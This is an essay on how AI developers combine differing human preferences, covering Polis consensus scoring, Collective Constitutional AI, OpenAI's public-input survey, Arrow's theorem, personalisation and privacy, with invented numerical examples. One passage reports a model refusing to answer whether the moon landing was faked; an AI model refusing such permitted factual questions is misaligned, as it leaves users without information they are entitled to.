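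The method needs no rater identities, but different groups can produce the same splits. Suppose half of the raters rank the responses as faith-based, mixed, secular, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair splits 50–50, and the mixed response is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them mixed, faith-based, secular and the rest reverse that order, every pair still splits 50–50, but the mixed response is the favourite of half the raters. The same set of functions is perfectly calibrated to both populations, and Halpern and colleagues accept that no method could recover the true groups from this information.

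They also prove that a developer can remove functions with extreme preferences without losing too much calibration. They call a function an outlier if its rate of disagreement with the raters exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest achievable rate, plus a small allowance. This definition is meant to exclude harmful views, but it doesn't distinguish them from unusual ones, so it could also exclude an ordinary minority. Suppose two groups disagree about every pair, as in the running example, and the multiple is 4. With perfect calibration, any group that makes up less than a fifth of the raters would count as an outlier. Real groups agree about many answers, which makes this less likely.

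A calibrated set still has to be turned into a reply. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or combining them, letting users pick a model that suits them, or choosing one at random according to the weights. Random choice would do badly for the religious users who split 65–35. They would get the response they want 54.5% of the time, for an average value of 5.45. That is less than they would get from the majority's favourite and much less than the 8 from the mixed response. If users could pick for themselves, they would all get 10.

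## Responses and rules that several groups accept

In the invented example, the mixed response is worth 8 to everyone but keeps losing under rules that count wins, because it is nobody's favourite. A comparison shows which of two responses a person prefers but not whether they would be content with either one, which a developer can ask directly. Suppose people approve of any response worth at least 6 to them. Non-religious people then approve of the secular and mixed responses and religious people of the faith-based and mixed ones, so only the mixed response has everyone's approval.

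Approval votes would also show when a group finds a response unacceptable, which comparisons can miss. In the earlier variant where religious people find the passage on faith patronising, they would stop approving of the mixed response, even though their comparisons don't change. The weakness of approval votes is that each person decides privately what counts as good enough. If everyone approved only of responses worth at least 9, the mixed response would get no votes.

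### Scoring support in every group

Total support is a poor measure of agreement between groups, because one large group can supply most of it. Polis, an open-source website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, multiplies the groups' levels of support instead. Its score, group-aware consensus, is

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} a_g(s)$$

where $a_g(s)$ is the estimated share of group $g$ that agrees with statement $s$. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no supporters, however popular the statement is elsewhere.

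Suppose the people in the running example vote on two rules for replying to bereaved users. The figures are again invented, and this time members of the same group disagree.

| Rule | Religious (55%) | Non-religious (45%) | Total support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer religious comfort to anyone who is grieving | 95% | 30% | 66% | 0.285 |
| Mention religion only if the user does | 55% | 70% | 62% | 0.385 |

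A simple count of votes selects the first rule and group-aware consensus selects the second. Because group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' levels of support, an increase in a group's support matters more when that support is low. Raising one group's support from 30% to 60% doubles the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the score by an eighth.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest level of support in any group, which is the max-min rule applied to approval. For example, suppose two statements each have 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first is supported by 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one, or 60% of each. The second is supported by 30 people in each, which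 is 43% of the large group and all of the small one. Remesh's rule scores the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43. Polis's formula scores the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the large group doesn't support it.

A high score doesn't guarantee that every group accepts a statement. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) compares the score to air temperature, which a thermostat can set precisely without making anyone comfortable.

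### Which groups have to agree

Polis groups people by how they vote, not by religion or age. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines these groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The software replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and divides the map into clusters. A religious person who votes like most non-religious participants is placed in their cluster, which avoids the mistake of inferring that person's views from their religion.

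The choice of clusters can reverse the result. Suppose the votes in the example divide people mainly by politics, and both political clusters are 55% religious. If religion alone determines how people vote on the two rules, the first rule has 66% support in each cluster and the second has 62%. The first now wins, by 0.43 to 0.38, although nobody has changed their vote. The religious divide doesn't appear as a difference between the clusters because both have the same share of religious people.

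For this reason, Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division. To score a statement, they use each of the other statements to split participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They score the first statement across each split and average the results. One version of the score amounts to adding up how often each pair of people who approve of the statement disagree about the others. In tests on real votes, the new scores were less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But they still cannot detect a divide if nobody has submitted a statement about it.

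### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to write rules for a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, in which the model writes pairs of responses and an AI judge picks whichever better follows a written principle. These picks replace human comparisons about harm, but human comparisons still train the model to be helpful. Anthropic normally chooses the principles, which it calls a constitution, but for *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) it asked the public to supply them.

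A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them on race. After problems with the data in a pilot, the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all that were available, before adding their own. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

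The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples and removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant submissions. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution cannot give a model the means to do so. That left 275 statements. The average participant voted on about 38, so roughly 86% of the possible votes were missing and the clusters relied heavily on estimates.

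Polis's software found two opinion groups, though their published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the number of participants. The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% support in both groups, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other. The researchers then merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

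They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the standard one did.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
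| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by raters' choices (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, by raters' choices (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo ratings summarise how often each model beats the others. A gap of 22 points corresponds to the standard model winning about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The original table labels this score "harmfulness", but the paper's text treats it as harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether answers rely on stereotypes.

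These results show that public principles can produce a working model, but not that both opinion groups accept its answers, because nobody asked the participants to judge the answers. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. They chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. The results can't show, for example, whether older or poorer people supported a principle.

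### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part. A third were in the US, and all could read English. Each person ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained their choices, but did not vote on rules. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about the best answer.

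OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. This average could hide a very dissatisfied minority. It would still be 80% if 80% of participants agreed 90% of the time and the other 20% agreed only 40% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

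OpenAI tried two methods for turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among participants to later work. Unlike Polis, it did not require support from every group.

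Participants' rankings were advisory, and OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes included new guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica among the proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI explained that participants had judged individual responses without weighing wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the rankings. However, OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

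The same survey also asked participants what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid. They rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI released about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 prompts, in *CoVal*. The full version includes criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four mutually compatible criteria per prompt, those with the highest average ratings.

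Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion for giving relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but none about religion.

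Dropping criteria barely affected how well the scores predicted the crowd's overall ranking of new responses. The full version ordered 75% of pairs correctly, and the core version 76%. But accuracy against the crowd's average ranking would barely change if the scores got worse for only a few people. Both versions correctly predicted an individual's choice between two responses only a little over 60% of the time.

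### Setting out the range of views

In each answer, a model can describe several positions that people hold instead of looking for one that everyone accepts. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues named this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society regards as open to debate. They distinguished it from distributional pluralism, in which each answer may give a single view, but the views appear across answers in the same proportions as in a population.

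In the running example, a model that matched the population would write the secular response 45% of the time and the faith-based one 55%. Non-religious users would get an average value of 4.5 and religious users 5.5, well below the 8 that the mixed response gives both groups. Matching the population is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it does little for a user who gets only one reply.

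An Overton-pluralist reply might explain that some people find comfort in friends and routine, and others in prayer. This resembles the mixed response, but someone who is grieving may not want a list of coping strategies. Covering every view also takes space, and Hitzig and colleagues note that a response meeting all the criteria in their full version could be far too long. The approach works best when the user wants to understand a disagreement, such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy.

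### When there is no middle, and when there is a fact

Suppose everyone in the example valued the mixed response at only 1. With the same cut-off of 6, each response would have no support in at least one group, so all three would score 0. Group-aware consensus would then give the developer no reason to choose any of them.

Describing both sides doesn't always help either. If a user asks for an erotic story, a balanced account of attitudes to erotica would amount to a refusal. Even when the user asks only for an opinion, some people will object to a reply that treats their firmest moral conviction as one reasonable view among several. In these cases the developer has to take a side or give different users different answers.

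Questions of fact cause the opposite problem, since a middle position may be easy to find but wrong. Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of another agree that astronauts landed on the moon. The statement would score 0.38, well below the cut-off for the public constitution. If 10% of a population believed the landings were faked, a model that matched the population would give that answer in one conversation out of ten. An Overton-pluralist model would leave out the hoax theory only if someone had already ruled it out on the evidence, and a vote cannot replace that judgement.

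People who disagree about a fact may still agree about how a model should treat evidence. When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why the scientific consensus holds that it was real, while the model with the standard constitution refused to answer. The researchers chose prompts that would bring out differences, so the example doesn't show how often the models differ this way. But it suggests that the public should vote on principles for handling factual questions, and that the answers should be based on evidence.

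### Bland principles and lost minorities

Principles with broad support tend to be vague. Religious and non-religious people could both vote for "be respectful" and still disagree about whether an unrequested prayer is respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of disagreement can occur, and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases. OpenAI's survey used particular cases and found disagreements that a vote on general principles might have missed.

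Some evidence suggests that agreed principles produce a cautious model. On a test that compares a model's opinions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal, the public model matched every political group less closely than the standard model, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give political opinions. The weaker match is a failure only if people want a chatbot to share their politics, and the participants had voted for impartiality.

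The more serious objection is that consensus can discard what matters most to a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. This understates how well group-aware consensus protects an opinion group, but it is right about smaller minorities within a group. Suppose 10% of each opinion group reject a principle on religious grounds and everyone else supports it. The principle scores 0.81 and enters the constitution. If the same 10% propose a principle that nobody else supports, it scores 0.01, however much it matters to them.

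A minority's concerns can be included when other people are willing to support them. The public constitution asks for responses that are accessible to people with disabilities, and the public model's bias on disability fell comparatively far. The rule excludes concerns that other people oppose. It also excludes concerns they don't care about, because a "pass" vote doesn't count as agreement.

Written principles at least make the exclusion visible. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. A religious participant could read the final list, notice a missing principle and object, which is much harder with a pooled reward model. Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and having the AI judge apply statements more often when they had more consensus. A principle with a score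 of 0.3 would then guide a third as many judgements as one with 0.9. Minority principles would keep some influence, but the judge would sometimes apply a principle that most people had rejected.

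## Arguments for shared, group-specific and individual preferences

Experiments can show how a training method changes a model's answers and which people like the result, but not whether a religious minority has a claim to different answers or who should decide that. Writers on the subject defend four positions: pooling everyone's preferences, separating them by group, adapting the model to each person, and choosing the rule in an open collective decision.

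### The argument for pooling

1. Each person should count once.
2. A service that everyone shares should hold everyone to the same standard.
3. A developer should treat no one as a specimen of a group.
4. So a developer should train one model on everyone's preferences and ignore who belongs to which group.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defends voting, which counts each person once, because it makes people's equality concrete and transparent. But ordinary pooling counts comparisons rather than people. A defender of pooling can fix this with a better sample or with post-stratification, but both require the developer to record people's attributes, which conflicts with the wish to ignore groups.

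Pooling preferences can leave the same people in the minority every time, even when each person counts equally. Suppose a model trained this way answers 100 contested prompts, always giving the answer that 60% of people prefer. If the people in the majority change at random from prompt to prompt, each person can expect to get their preferred answer about 60 times, and only about 2% of people get it fewer than 50 times. But if the same 40% are in the minority on every prompt, they never get the answer they prefer.

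Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power of numbers, which leaves members of persistent minorities worse off. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) makes the related argument that a rule a system applies repeatedly should be judged by how it treats people across the whole sequence of decisions. A defender of pooling can blame the problem on always picking the majority's favourite rather than on having one model. The mixed response, for example, is also a single answer for everyone, and it is worth 8 to both groups. This defence fails when no good compromise exists.

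A common standard lets outsiders examine one model, which is far easier than examining millions. This is a better argument for it than equal treatment, because giving users identical text doesn't treat them equally if the text is valuable to one and worthless to another.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) argues that whether a common standard wrongs anyone depends partly on what alternatives people have. Its example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces users no more than a vegan supermarket does if they can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, but it does coerce them if everyone has to shop through that assistant. Pooling is therefore easier to defend for one chatbot among many than for one that people cannot avoid.

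*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) warns that demographic assumptions sort people into categories without their consent. A pooled model avoids such labels but still has defaults. The paper cites WebGPT, an earlier system that favoured Western examples when asked what a wedding looks like. Users can correct a default by asking for something else, but those whose preferences are far from it have to do so much more often.

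### The argument for group-specific preferences

1. Differences between groups often reflect legitimate values, not mistakes.
2. Averaging erases those values.
3. Exclusion happens to people as members of groups, so developers should correct it at that level.
4. So each group should have its own reward model or language model.

Groups can also differ because they read the instructions differently or know different facts, and neither reason entitles a group to its own model. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) want developers to preserve disagreement among "legitimate stakeholders", defined as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability a decision materially affects. This definition helps to settle whose preferences to consider, but not which should prevail. Still, the argument for group-specific models requires only that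 some differences reflect values, as preferences about prayer after a death clearly do.

Training a separate model for each group still averages preferences within that group. In the earlier case, where 65% of religious people and 10% of non-religious people want the faith-based response, separate models give 24% of the population a response they don't want, compared with 40% if everyone gets the secular response. But about four-fifths of that 24% are religious people who wanted the secular response. They would have received it under pooling, but lose it because of how the developer classified them. Their complaint seems stronger than that of people who are outvoted, because they were stereotyped. It is weaker if users choose their group's model and can leave it.

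In PRISM, all-white US panels picked models that served non-white people worse, which is some evidence that leaving a group out can hurt its members. But someone has to choose which attributes define the groups. A developer might separate believers from non-believers, or Catholics from Hindus, and might overlook disability altogether. A defender of group-specific training can reply that past discrimination shows which categories matter most. That is a good reason to check a model's results by religion and ethnicity, but a weaker reason to use these labels to choose which answers a person gets, because they often predict individual preferences poorly.

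Separate models may also divide the public. Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to one facing friends who disagree about where to eat and might do better to split up. But they note that splitting can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. Kirk and colleagues add the risk of polarisation. Steingrüber and Baum, however, regard a variety of differently aligned systems as protection against coercion. Much depends on whether people choose their model. Someone who picks a chatbot from a religious publisher knows that other people get different answers, but someone whom a system has classified without telling them may not.

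### The argument for individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should adapt models to single users. Her argument has four main premises:

1. No way of combining different people's preferences is neutral.
2. A model trained on combined preferences suits an average user who may not exist.
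3. Adapting to each user helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.
4. Fixed limits can contain the risks.
5. So language models should learn individual preferences.

She supports the claim about neutrality with Arrow's theorem, which needs a discussion of its own.

In describing the average user, Gârbacea combines two different criticisms of aggregated models, that they partly satisfy everyone but fully satisfy no one, and that they follow the majority's preferences. The first applies to the mixed response, but a response worth 8 out of 10 to everyone is not a bad result. The second applies to pooled training in the invented example. It also applies to Gârbacea's own example, in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers, 40% prefer caveats, and the resulting model is direct. Her objection that the 40% are outvoted is stronger than her objection that the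 responses are bland.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person. Personalising help with grammar may not harm anyone else, but if the bereaved user asks for a funeral notice, the whole family will read it, and a model of the user's taste is not enough to decide how religious it should be.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. In PRISM-X, compared with pooled training, individual training raised people's ratings of whole conversations by only about 1.5 points out of 100.

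Gârbacea answers, among other objections, the claim that billions of personal models would need too much computing power. She replies that each user needs only a small adapter, and that one existing system serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. She also points to methods that learn from a few examples. Her answer is good on computing power but weaker on data, because a new user has supplied no examples, and she accepts that this problem remains.

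Another objection to personalisation is that no one could audit billions of models that all behave differently. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because a model can adapt its style to each user while keeping the same commitments on accuracy and safety. She would limit personalisation according to whom a behaviour affects, whereas Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits according to who decides them, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one.

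| Behaviour | Gârbacea's limit | Who decides, according to Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level, style | Adapt freely | The user |
| Contested political or moral content | Adapt with safeguards | The company, within the law |
| Incitement to genocide | Never adapt | The law |

The two schemes can conflict. Gârbacea would never let a model adapt its facts to the user, but most false statements are legal, so Kirk and colleagues would leave many of them to each company's discretion. Replies about God to a grieving person probably fall in the middle row, where companies may consider profit when they decide. Even with limits on personalisation, therefore, someone still has to settle many of the hardest disputes for everyone.

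Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is less convincing. She says that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is also manipulation, through homogenisation, and cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. But outsiders can observe how a shared default influences people, whereas a personal model could exploit one user's weaknesses in private. She acknowledges that a personal model might gradually change what its user wants. She claims that transparency, user control and adversarial testing would make the risks manageable, but this is a prediction rather than a finding.

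### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes four:

- Unrestricted domain: the method can handle any coherent individual preferences.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
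- Non-dictatorship: no one person's strict preferences always determine the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With three or more options, no method that always produces a consistent ranking meets all four conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to RLHF and concludes that any rule meeting the other conditions must give all authority to one rater.

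Pooled training avoids dictatorship by giving up independence. In the three-response case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, A ranks above B when they are the only two responses, but adding C puts B above A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening independence as the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow, and doing so leaves many methods to choose from.

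A developer can also use more than rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in comparing how well off different people are. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. If they are meaningful, ranking responses by average value meets all of his conditions. In the invented example, the mixed response averages 8 and the secular one 4.5, whatever anyone thinks of the faith-based response. However, averaging requires a common scale, which no set of comparisons between responses can establish.

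Gârbacea grants that Arrow's formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, because his theorem concerns rankings of separate options and RLHF fits continuous scores. She still holds that no aggregation is value-neutral, which she calls the core insight. This is fair, since choosing which condition to give up is a value judgement. But she later refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which does not follow, because a developer can have good reasons for giving up independence.

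Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the conditions a method for aggregating preferences should meet depend on the decision being made. An election picks a winner from a fixed list, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so some traditional conditions have no clear equivalent in RLHF.

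Arrow's theorem is also not a reason to prefer personal models. Gârbacea wants public deliberation to set the limits that apply to every user. People will disagree about those limits, and the theorem will apply again when someone combines their views.

A theorem of Sen's is harder to reconcile with personalisation. According to *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, no rule can handle all possible preferences, respect unanimity and give individuals even minimal rights to decide some matters themselves. Suppose an assistant could show a satire about prayer to a believer, to a non-believer or to nobody. The believer would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have it influence him. The non-believer would most like her to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

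If each controls their own reading, he reads it and she doesn't, yet both would have preferred that she read it instead of him. Gârbacea could reply that people's wishes about what others read should not count. That limit is sensible, but it is also a collective decision about which preferences matter.

### The argument for an explicit collective decision

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions:

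1. Training on many people's feedback always applies some rule for combining it.
2. Different rules can give different results from the same feedback.
3. A wider range of people should have a say, because this makes a system fairer, better informed and more widely accepted.
4. So developers should decide openly whose feedback to use and how to combine it.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a model, not a procedure for deciding on those norms, which could be left to either experts or the public. The distinction is useful, but it does not hold when a developer gives raters no guidelines, because the raters' choices then determine the norms as well as transmit them.

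Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the effect of the rule with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B 12–11. The ranked-pairs method uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10 and C beats A 15–8. It drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and puts B first.

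The losing side is most likely to ask how the developer counted preferences when the division is close, so the choice of rule still matters in such cases. A sceptic could object that this example is a contrived near-tie, and that in PRISM the choice mattered mainly in the middle of the ranking.

The premise about participation doesn't specify who should participate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whom to include in a decision as an ongoing problem in democratic theory. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects, including young children and animals, who would need representatives. They suggest representative assemblies, elected delegates, or letting people pass their vote to someone they trust. None of these methods determines whether a chatbot's answers about Islam affect Muslims who never use it.

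The choice of aggregation rule is just as open to dispute. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying a rule correctly, choosing the rule, and having the authority to choose it. A company could publish its rule and apply it perfectly without having that authority.

Steingrüber and Baum call the underlying difficulty a bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure assumes norms that people could reasonably reject, such as that votes should be equal. If the procedure lacks a justification, so does its result. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes formal methods for selecting a voting rule, including one based on consistency. But someone must still decide that consistency is the right criterion. They must also decide which rules are eligible, because a rule that always chose the secular response would be perfectly consistent.

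The regress weakens the claim that an open procedure is legitimate because it is democratic. It does not favour the other three positions, since a developer who pools, separates or personalises preferences has also chosen whose count and how. People can at least dispute a choice that is made openly.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes how such a system could work. A jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, votes on candidate responses to each user message. The main experiments use instant-runoff voting because its outcome does not change when a near-copy of a response is added. This rule is explicit, but it can eliminate the response with the highest average value. In the invented example, a jury that matched the population would eliminate that response, the mixed one, first because it is nobody's favourite. The faith-based response would then win by 55% to 45%.

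### Preferences that should not count

A fair procedure can still produce a bad result. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, notes that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of its results. If 90% of raters enjoyed a reply that defamed a small religious sect, none of the four arguments would justify writing it. It would harm people outside the conversation, whether it came from a pooled, group-specific or personal model.

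Safety has to be a constraint rather than one more preference to weigh. Suppose a reward gives 70% of the weight to helpfulness and 30% to safety. Working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a total of 7. General advice on protecting the network scores 3 and 10, for a total of 5.1, so the model would give the instructions. To prevent this, Bao and colleagues would apply safety, legal and privacy constraints before optimising anything else.

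It is less clear which behaviour harms others. Gârbacea reserves universal rules for behaviour that affects other people and lets users control matters such as tone, but a warmly approving tone with a man who is furious with his wife may make things worse for her. Dai and Fleisig similarly separate preferences that developers can personalise, such as how best to explain a mathematics problem, from judgements that affect all users, such as how best to discuss a conspiracy theory.

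Errors of fact need different treatment from differences in taste. Conitzer and colleagues expect feedback from more people to make a system more accurate, and Condorcet's jury theorem supports this if raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 101 independent raters has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Adding raters can therefore make the majority more likely to be wrong when a misconception is widespread. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions.

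Someone must also set the safety minimum. Steingrüber and Baum worry that the norms everyone accepts would be too weak to regulate a system, and that stronger norms would impose some people's values on others. They suggest combining public input with expert judgement, and in one version experts could veto particular considerations. A veto could block dangerous content, but a careless or prejudiced expert might use it to exclude an unpopular religious view. Experts should therefore have to justify a veto by stating a harm, not just their disapproval.

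### The privacy cost of religion and ethnicity

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, prohibits processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin or religious beliefs, among other sensitive categories, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer can ask for consent when recruiting raters, who know they are taking part in a study. Consent is harder to get from users who mention a funeral or a fast in passing and do not expect the system to classify them.

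Developers who don't ask users about sensitive characteristics can still be subject to Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article can cover data that reveals such a characteristic only indirectly. The case concerned declarations published online that named people's partners and so could reveal their sexual orientation. A stored inference that a user is probably Muslim would raise the same issue, and so might a personal profile that says "likes replies that quote the Quran". Gârbacea acknowledges that systems can infer sensitive traits from seemingly innocent preferences.

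Inferring users' group membership also produces many false labels when the group is small. Suppose 2% of users belong to a religion, and a system correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It then correctly flags 1.8% of all users and wrongly flags 4.9%, so only 27% of the flagged users belong to the religion. The system would mislabel the rest on a sensitive trait. Kirk and colleagues consider profiling and invasions of privacy more likely when a system infers traits than when users state their preferences.

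All four positions require some personal data, but the kind and amount differ. Pooling doesn't require demographic attributes for training, but the developer needs them to check whether the model fails a religious minority. Group-specific models require the user's group as well as the raters'. Individual models may not require demographic labels, but they hold far more information about each person. A collective decision requires attributes to make its jury representative.

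Removing names from raters' records only partly protects their identities. PRISM had only three Sikh participants, so age and country alone might be enough to identify one of them. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping attributes separate from conversations and publishing only totals for large groups. For users, storing the instruction "mention religion only if I do" is safer than storing their religion, because a person of any faith or none might give that instruction.

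### A religious question on which believers disagree

Suppose a user who has named their religion writes, "My mother wanted to be cremated. Does our faith allow it?" Of that religion's members, 60% think their faith forbids cremation and 40% think it allows cremation.

A pooled model might give whatever answer outsiders find kindest, such as advice to follow the mother's wishes. A model trained on the preferences of the religion's own members would serve the 40% little better. With a small drift penalty, training could amplify the 60–40 split until the model almost always answered "forbidden". A personal model might infer the user's existing view and repeat it, which would not help someone who asked because they did not know.

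A vote among believers cannot settle a question of doctrine if the religion leaves doctrine to its clergy or scriptures, but it could settle how the model should handle such questions. Where disagreement is stable, Bao and colleagues suggest preserving several positions, adapting to a legitimate context or involving the people affected. For example, the model could accurately report which branches permit cremation, ask which one the family follows, and use the answer in that conversation without storing it.

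A believer who thinks that only one branch teaches the truth may still object that a list of positions misrepresents the religion. But the alternative is for the developer to decide which branch is true, and neither its raters nor its engineers have any standing to do that.

### A safety rating on which men and women differ

Suppose a man asks a model for a joke about a female colleague to send to the whole office. Among raters, 54% of women and 44% of men call the model's draft unsafe. These numbers are invented, but men also gave lower toxicity ratings than women in the US–German study.

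If the developer blocks any reply that more than half of raters call unsafe, a panel with equal numbers of men and women allows the joke, because 49% object, but a panel that is 70% women blocks it, because 51% object. Separate models for men and women would refuse the joke to women and write it for men. That would be perverse, and a personal model would have the same flaw, because the joke is most likely to hurt the colleague, not the person who asked for it.

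A shared standard is therefore much easier to defend for the joke than for cremation, but pooling does not settle whose ratings should set it. A developer could block the joke if a majority of either gender objects, or give women's ratings more weight because women are its target. Giving women more weight would violate anonymity, the usual democratic requirement that the result should not depend on who cast which vote. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that requirement should apply to AI feedback, since some raters may have more relevant experience. But 46% of women did not object, so gender is only a rough guide to that experience.

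The choice of threshold may matter more than the weights. A developer who blocked anything that at least 40% of raters called unsafe would refuse the joke under all of these rules, while a developer who set the threshold at 60% would allow it under all of them. A lower threshold prevents more harm but also blocks more harmless jokes. Whatever the threshold, a shared standard requires the developer to know the gender of the raters, who can agree to give it, but not the gender of the man who asked for the joke.
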